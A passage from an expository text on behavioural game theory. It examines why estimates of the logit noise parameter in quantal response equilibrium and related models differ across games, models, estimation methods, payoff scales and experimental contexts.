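| Ochs, rounds 1–16 | QRE | 0.54 (1982 cents) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
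| Ochs, rounds 33–48 | QRE | 0.30 (1982 cents) | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Repeated traveler's dilemma, R = 5 | QRE | 8.5 (cents) | 129 | 15 |
| Repeated traveler's dilemma, R = 80 | QRE | 8.5 (cents) | 279 | 33 |
| Matching pennies with safe and risky options | QRE with risk aversion | 0.15 (utility) | 1 | 6.7 |
| Selten and Chmura, first game | QRE | 0.95 (points) | 10 | 10.5 |
| 11–20 game, Baseline | QRE | 3.10 (points) | 28 | 9.0 |
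| 11–20 game, Baseline | Noisy introspection with types | 1.86 (points) | 28 | 15 |
| 11–20 game, Baseline | Level-k, highest request at level 0, logit errors | 7.14 (points) | 28 | 3.9 |
| 11–20 game, Baseline | Level-k, random level 0, logit errors | 1.30 (points) | 28 | 22 |

Rapoport and Boebel's µ is more than seven times the first µ for Ochs, but the two are similar relative to the payoffs. After rescaling, the QRE estimates still differ by a factor of about 16.

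The payoff range is a crude measure because it depends on the two most extreme outcomes, which may rarely occur. In the traveler's dilemma, raising the penalty from 5 to 80 cents more than doubles the range, although the same µ describes behavior reasonably well at both penalties. Differences in the last column of less than a factor of two or three therefore mean little.

Readers also have to check how each paper defines λ. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), λ is the amount of noise, so λ = 0 means a perfect best response, whereas in most papers on QRE it means random choice.

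### The same choices under different models

The estimates in the last four rows of the table all come from the same 216 choices in the Baseline version of the 11–20 game, yet the largest µ is more than five times the smallest. Sampling error can't explain this difference, because Goeree and colleagues report standard errors of 0.25 for the QRE estimate, 0.15 for noisy introspection, and 0.51 and 0.16 for the two level-k models.

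The models differ in how large a payoff difference players perceive between requests. When level 0 requests 20, a level-1 player who requests 19 is sure to win the bonus and earn 39 points, while the next best request earns 20. With µ = 1.86, this player would request something other than 19 less than once in ten thousand choices. Subjects' requests were far more spread out than that, so the model needs a large µ to fit them. At µ = 7.14, level-1 players still request 19 about three quarters of the time.

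If level 0 chooses at random, a level-1 player expects only a one in ten chance of the bonus. A request of 19 is then worth 21 points on average, and requests of 18 and 20 are worth 20 each. These differences are so small that a µ of 1.30 spreads the requests out, and the player chooses 19 only 43 percent of the time.

Another reason µ is larger in QRE than in noisy introspection is that QRE has to treat every difference between people as noise, while noisy introspection attributes some of these differences to how many steps of reasoning each person takes. The µ estimated with one model therefore can't be used to predict the µ estimated with another, even for the same people in the same game.

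### Two ways to estimate one equilibrium

Researchers can also get different values of µ from the same model, depending on how they fit it. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted QRE by comparing the observed choices with the model's exact equilibria. This is slow in large games because a computer has to solve for the equilibrium many times. Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed a shortcut in 2005. If players are in a QRE, their beliefs match the true choice frequencies, so a researcher can calculate each option's expected payoff from the frequencies in the data. The researcher then finds the λ at which logit responses to those payoffs best fit the observed choices.

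Turocy applied both methods to Ochs's data.

| Rounds | λ, equilibrium method | λ, shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | effectively infinite | 0 |

Bland and Turocy prove a result that explains the zero in the last row. When the shortcut gives a positive λ, the fitted choices earn the same total payoff as the observed choices, with both totals calculated from the observed frequencies. In rounds 49 to 52, Row and Column together earned about 0.79 cents per play by this calculation, but coin tosses would have earned 0.82. Any λ above zero raises the fitted payoff above 0.82, further from what the players earned, so the shortcut gives zero.

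Turocy also compared the two methods on his 100 simulated samples of 50 plays, where the true λ was 1.5. The equilibrium method gave 1.50 on average and the shortcut gave 1.35, so the shortcut understated players' precision by about 10 percent. It gave the lower estimate in 86 of the 100 samples. The shortcut probably underestimates λ because the frequencies in a small sample differ by chance from the true ones, which weakens the measured relationship between payoffs and choices.

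Turocy repeated the simulations under the headings of O'Neill's game and Rapoport and Boebel's game to find out whether the bias was peculiar to Ochs's game. But his code runs Ochs's game in all three cases, so the extra simulations test only other values of λ. With a true λ of 1.3, the average estimates were 1.33 and 1.14. With a true λ of 0.25, they were 0.47 and 0.40, both too high. Neither method can return an estimate below zero, so with so little data, overestimates outweigh underestimates.

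The bias is small compared with the sampling error. At λ = 1.5, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.78 under either method. The bias also can't explain the gap in rounds 1 to 16, where the shortcut's estimate is little more than half the other one. Those rounds contain far more than 50 plays, and with that much data the two methods should nearly agree if the players are in a logit equilibrium, so a large gap suggests that they are not. Turocy thinks the bias may matter less to researchers who need λ only to estimate something else, such as risk aversion.

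### Multiplying the payoffs

If µ were a fixed trait of people, larger payoffs would make their choices more precise. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested this in an experiment published in 2000. In their base game of asymmetric matching pennies, Row earned 9 units for a match on Top and Left and 1 for a match on Bottom and Right, and Column earned 1 for a mismatch. They multiplied Column's payoffs by four in a second version and both players' payoffs by four in a third. In the Nash equilibrium of all three, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left a tenth of the time.

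A logit equilibrium changes when all the payoffs quadruple and µ stays the same. With µ = 0.67 units, it predicts 89 percent Top and 24 percent Left in the base game, but 67 percent Top and 11 percent Left in the third version, which has the quadrupled payoffs. In both games, subjects chose Top roughly 60 percent of the time and Left roughly a quarter of the time. McKelvey and his coauthors concluded that the data gave little support to the predicted effect of payoff size. The model fitted significantly better when they let players differ in precision.

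One way to reconcile these data with QRE is to let µ rise in proportion to the payoffs, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Risk aversion reduces the rise in µ that is needed. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's estimate for these games implies that utility is proportional to the payoff raised to the power 0.57, so quadrupling the payoffs multiplies utility by only about 2.2.

Compte's µ is exactly proportional to payoffs because he sets precision at the highest level at which repeated logit responses still converge, and convergence depends only on the ratio of payoffs to µ. The smallest µ that allows convergence is about 0.6 in the base game and 2.4 in the third version. He therefore predicts 88 percent Top and 22 percent Left in both. This fits the lack of change in choices between the two games and is close to Column's choices, but it overstates Row's attraction to the large prize as badly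 as plain QRE does.

These experiments used small stakes and scaled payoffs only by a factor of four. They give reason to doubt that a µ estimated in cents still applies when payoffs change in size, but they do not show that µ always grows in exact proportion to payoffs.

### Precision as something players pay for

Players may also choose how careful to be in each game. In *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020), each player first chooses the precision λ that is best given how the others behave, and then chooses an option. Higher precision costs more. The resulting choices form a logit equilibrium in which players may have different precisions. The ordinary logit equilibrium is a limiting case for certain sequences of cost functions. For example, if the cost of precision is almost zero up to some value and extremely high beyond it, everyone chooses about that value.

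To see how this affects µ, suppose a precision of λ costs 100λ cents. If one of two options pays d cents more than the other and P is the probability of choosing it, increasing λ raises the expected payoff at a rate of d² × P × (1 − P). The player keeps raising λ until this rate falls to 100. The next table shows the result for the three payoff differences used in the first section.

| Payoff difference | Chosen µ | Probability of a mistake |
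|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | infinite | 50% |
| 40 cents | 15 cents | 6.7% |
| 120 cents | 24 cents | 0.7% |

A difference of eight cents is not worth any effort, so the player chooses at random. When the difference rises from 40 to 120 cents, mistakes become rarer but µ goes up, because the player doesn't need much precision to act on a large difference. When it rises from 40 to 160 cents, µ nearly doubles, from 15 to 29. A researcher who estimated µ separately in these games would conclude that people had become noisier as the stakes rose, although they were making fewer mistakes. On this account, the trait that might carry over to another game is how much effort the player needs to be precise, rather than µ, which results from it.

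In the one-shot matching pennies game with the 320-cent prize, Row made fewer mistakes than Column despite having less at stake. Assuming that precision is costly does not reconcile QRE with this result. If both players have the same cost function and the marginal cost of precision never falls, the player with less at stake may choose a higher λ but should not make fewer mistakes. Row's mistaken belief about Column remains the simpler explanation.

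### The same game after different experiences

Noise can also change while the payoffs, subject pool and rules stay the same. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) had randomly paired subjects decide in each of 300 rounds whether to invest in a joint project. A number θ varied across rounds, and higher values made investing less attractive. When θ is between 47 and 63, it is an equilibrium for both players to invest and also for neither to invest.

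Frydman and Nunnari showed half of their subjects values of θ from a wide distribution and the other half values from a narrow one. They compared the two groups in rounds with the same θ, where the games were identical. Subjects used to the wide distribution chose more randomly, so pairs of them coordinated less often. Frydman and Nunnari propose that people perceive numbers imprecisely, much as they perceive weights or sounds, and adjust their limited precision to the range they expect. Under this explanation, people who expect a wider range perceive each value less clearly.

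In a second experiment, subjects played the same games against a computer and knew exactly what it would do. They still made errors, and Frydman and Nunnari estimate that about half of the noise in the first experiment came from imprecise perception of the payoffs. The rest came from other sources, such as uncertainty about what another person would do.

Neither QRE nor noisy introspection with a fixed µ predicts a difference between the two groups, because in both models a player's choice depends only on the payoffs of the current game. An estimate of µ may therefore partly reflect which other games the subjects played in the same session.

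### Noise in 2,416 games

Goeree and Holt suggested reading the error parameter as a measure of how complex a game is. Testing this requires many games played by similar subjects. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected choices for both roles in 1,208 computer-generated two-by-two games, giving 2,416 different decisions. Each of 4,673 people in the United States played 20 games online against changing opponents, without feedback, for a total of 93,460 choices. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points, at a cent per point, but only one randomly selected game was paid, so an option worth ten points more was worth only half a cent more on average.

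Each model's score measures how well it predicts choices in games held back from the estimation. Random choice scores 0, and a neural network that predicts choices directly from the payoffs scores 100. The network has no built-in theory of behavior, and its accuracy serves as an estimate of how predictable the choices are. Nash equilibrium scored 22.

Zhu and colleagues then had a second kind of network set µ separately for each game, using only the payoff matrix, and left the rest of the behavioral model unchanged. The next table shows scores from the study's preprint (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024). All these models allow for risk aversion.

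| Model | Same noise in every game | Own noise set for each game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, noisy | 82% | 91% |
| Level 2, noisy | 79% | 87% |
| QRE | 78% | 86% |
| Level 2, others' noise may differ from own | 86% | 94% |
| QRE, others' noise may differ from own | 86% | 94% |

Letting the noise parameter µ vary by game improves every model by eight or nine points and closes half of the gap between the level-1 model and the neural network. With one µ for all games, a model in which players respond noisily to an opponent who chooses at random predicts behavior better than QRE does, as we would expect if people who play a game once have not learned what others do.

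The fourth row is close to noisy introspection with two steps, as long as the noise that players attribute to others is at least as large as their own. Separating the two parameters raises the fixed-noise score from 79 to 86 percent. When networks set both, the score is 96 percent. The average precision is then 9.28 for players' own choices and 1.09 for the choices they attribute to others, so on average players act as if others were about eight and a half times as noisy as themselves. Some of this gap may come from people who click at random, since the model can represent them only as noise.

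Zhu and colleagues also conclude that differences between games matter more for players' own noise than for the noise they attribute to others, but the evidence for this is less clear. When only the attributed noise varies between games, the level-2 model scores 74 percent, well below the 86 percent it reaches with both parameters fixed. The flexible model can reproduce the fixed one, so it should not do so much worse, and the network may have been hard to train.

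### What makes a game noisy

Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of the games that predict the noise. They started with 18 features and used a regression method that drops weak predictors, which left seven. A positive weight in the table means choices are noisier when the feature is larger or present.

| Feature of the game | Weight |
|---|---|
| Player's highest possible payoff minus the other's | +0.85 |
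| An equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoffs | −0.80 |
| Variance of the player's payoffs | +0.40 |
| Steps of best-response reasoning before the answer stops changing | +0.38 |
| Player's highest possible payoff | +0.30 |
| Trade-offs between the player's two options | +0.28 |
| Payoffs differ between players who make corresponding choices | −0.09 |

The trade-off measure is zero if one option is at least as good as the other whatever the opponent does. It grows when each option is much better than the other against one of the opponent's moves and much worse against another.

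Some of these features plausibly make a game harder to think about, but others may only measure the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff in a game by five raises the player's highest payoff and the variance, but makes the game no harder to understand. The computer drew the payoffs of some games from a narrow range near 1 and those of others from anywhere up to 50. If people judge payoffs relative to the other numbers in the matrix, as the payoff-scaling experiment suggests, a single µ in points will be too large for games with small payoffs and too small for games with large ones. Part of the improvement from game-specific noise may come from correcting this.

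The features also leave most of the variation unexplained. Together they account for a third of the differences in players' own noise, while the same procedure accounts for 2 percent of the differences in the noise players attribute to others.

To check that the index built from these features measures difficulty, Zhu and colleagues ran 500 new games with 1,008 new people and asked them after each choice how sure they were that they had picked their best option. People took longer and were less sure in games with a higher index, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.24. These relationships are real but weak, each accounting for about 5 or 6 percent of the variation between games. Complexity seems to be part of what µ measures. The study can't show whether µ is also a stable trait of individuals, because it averages the choices of about 39 people in each game.

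### Using an old estimate in a new game

A µ from one game is most useful in another when both games come from the same experiment, have payoffs of similar size, and are analysed with the same model and estimation method. A single λ of 1.05 does reasonably well in all 12 of Selten and Chmura's games, and Noti uses it to infer payoffs from choices. In the first of those games, suppose we don't know the 10 points Row earns at Top and Left. In one session Row played Top 11 percent of the time and Column played Left 68 percent of the time. Solving the logit equation for the missing payoff gives 10.8 points, while assuming a Nash equilibrium gives 13.7. This is a favourable case, since the λ comes from the same data. Over all the games, Noti found that QRE inferred payoffs more accurately than Nash equilibrium, but a few of the QRE estimates were far off.

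Applying an estimate of µ to another game requires choosing its units, even when the games are closely related. When Goeree and colleagues applied µ = 1.86 from the 11–20 game to the versions with amounts from 1 to 10, they kept it in points. A point was worth twice as much money in those versions, so the same µ rose from 0.47 to 0.93 Swiss francs, and from a fifteenth of the payoff range to about a ninth. The predictions were good, so keeping µ fixed in points worked tolerably well, but nobody has compared this with keeping it fixed in francs or as a share of the range.

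A µ calculated from the payoff matrix predicts choices better than a constant µ in new games of the kind Zhu and colleagues generated. They trained their models on the main experiment and tested them on the 500 new games. The level-1 model explained 76 percent of the variation in choices with constant noise and 85 percent with game-specific noise. But the same program generated both sets of games and left out every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, so the study did not test its noise estimates in asymmetric matching pennies.

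The growth factor t is easier to carry over in one respect, because it is a ratio and has no units, but its value still depends on the setting. In one-shot matrix games, Goeree and Holt's value is 4.1 and the ratio in Zhu and colleagues' data is 8.5. The information cascade experiments imply about 1.4 per step, perhaps because people who can see what others did can more easily imagine what they were thinking. For a new one-shot matrix game, 4 is a sensible starting value for t, and it is worth checking whether the prediction changes much at 8. In the running example with µ = 20, Row plays Top more than 99 percent of the time at either value, but Column's probability of playing Right falls from 78 percent at t = 4 to about 67 percent at t = 8.
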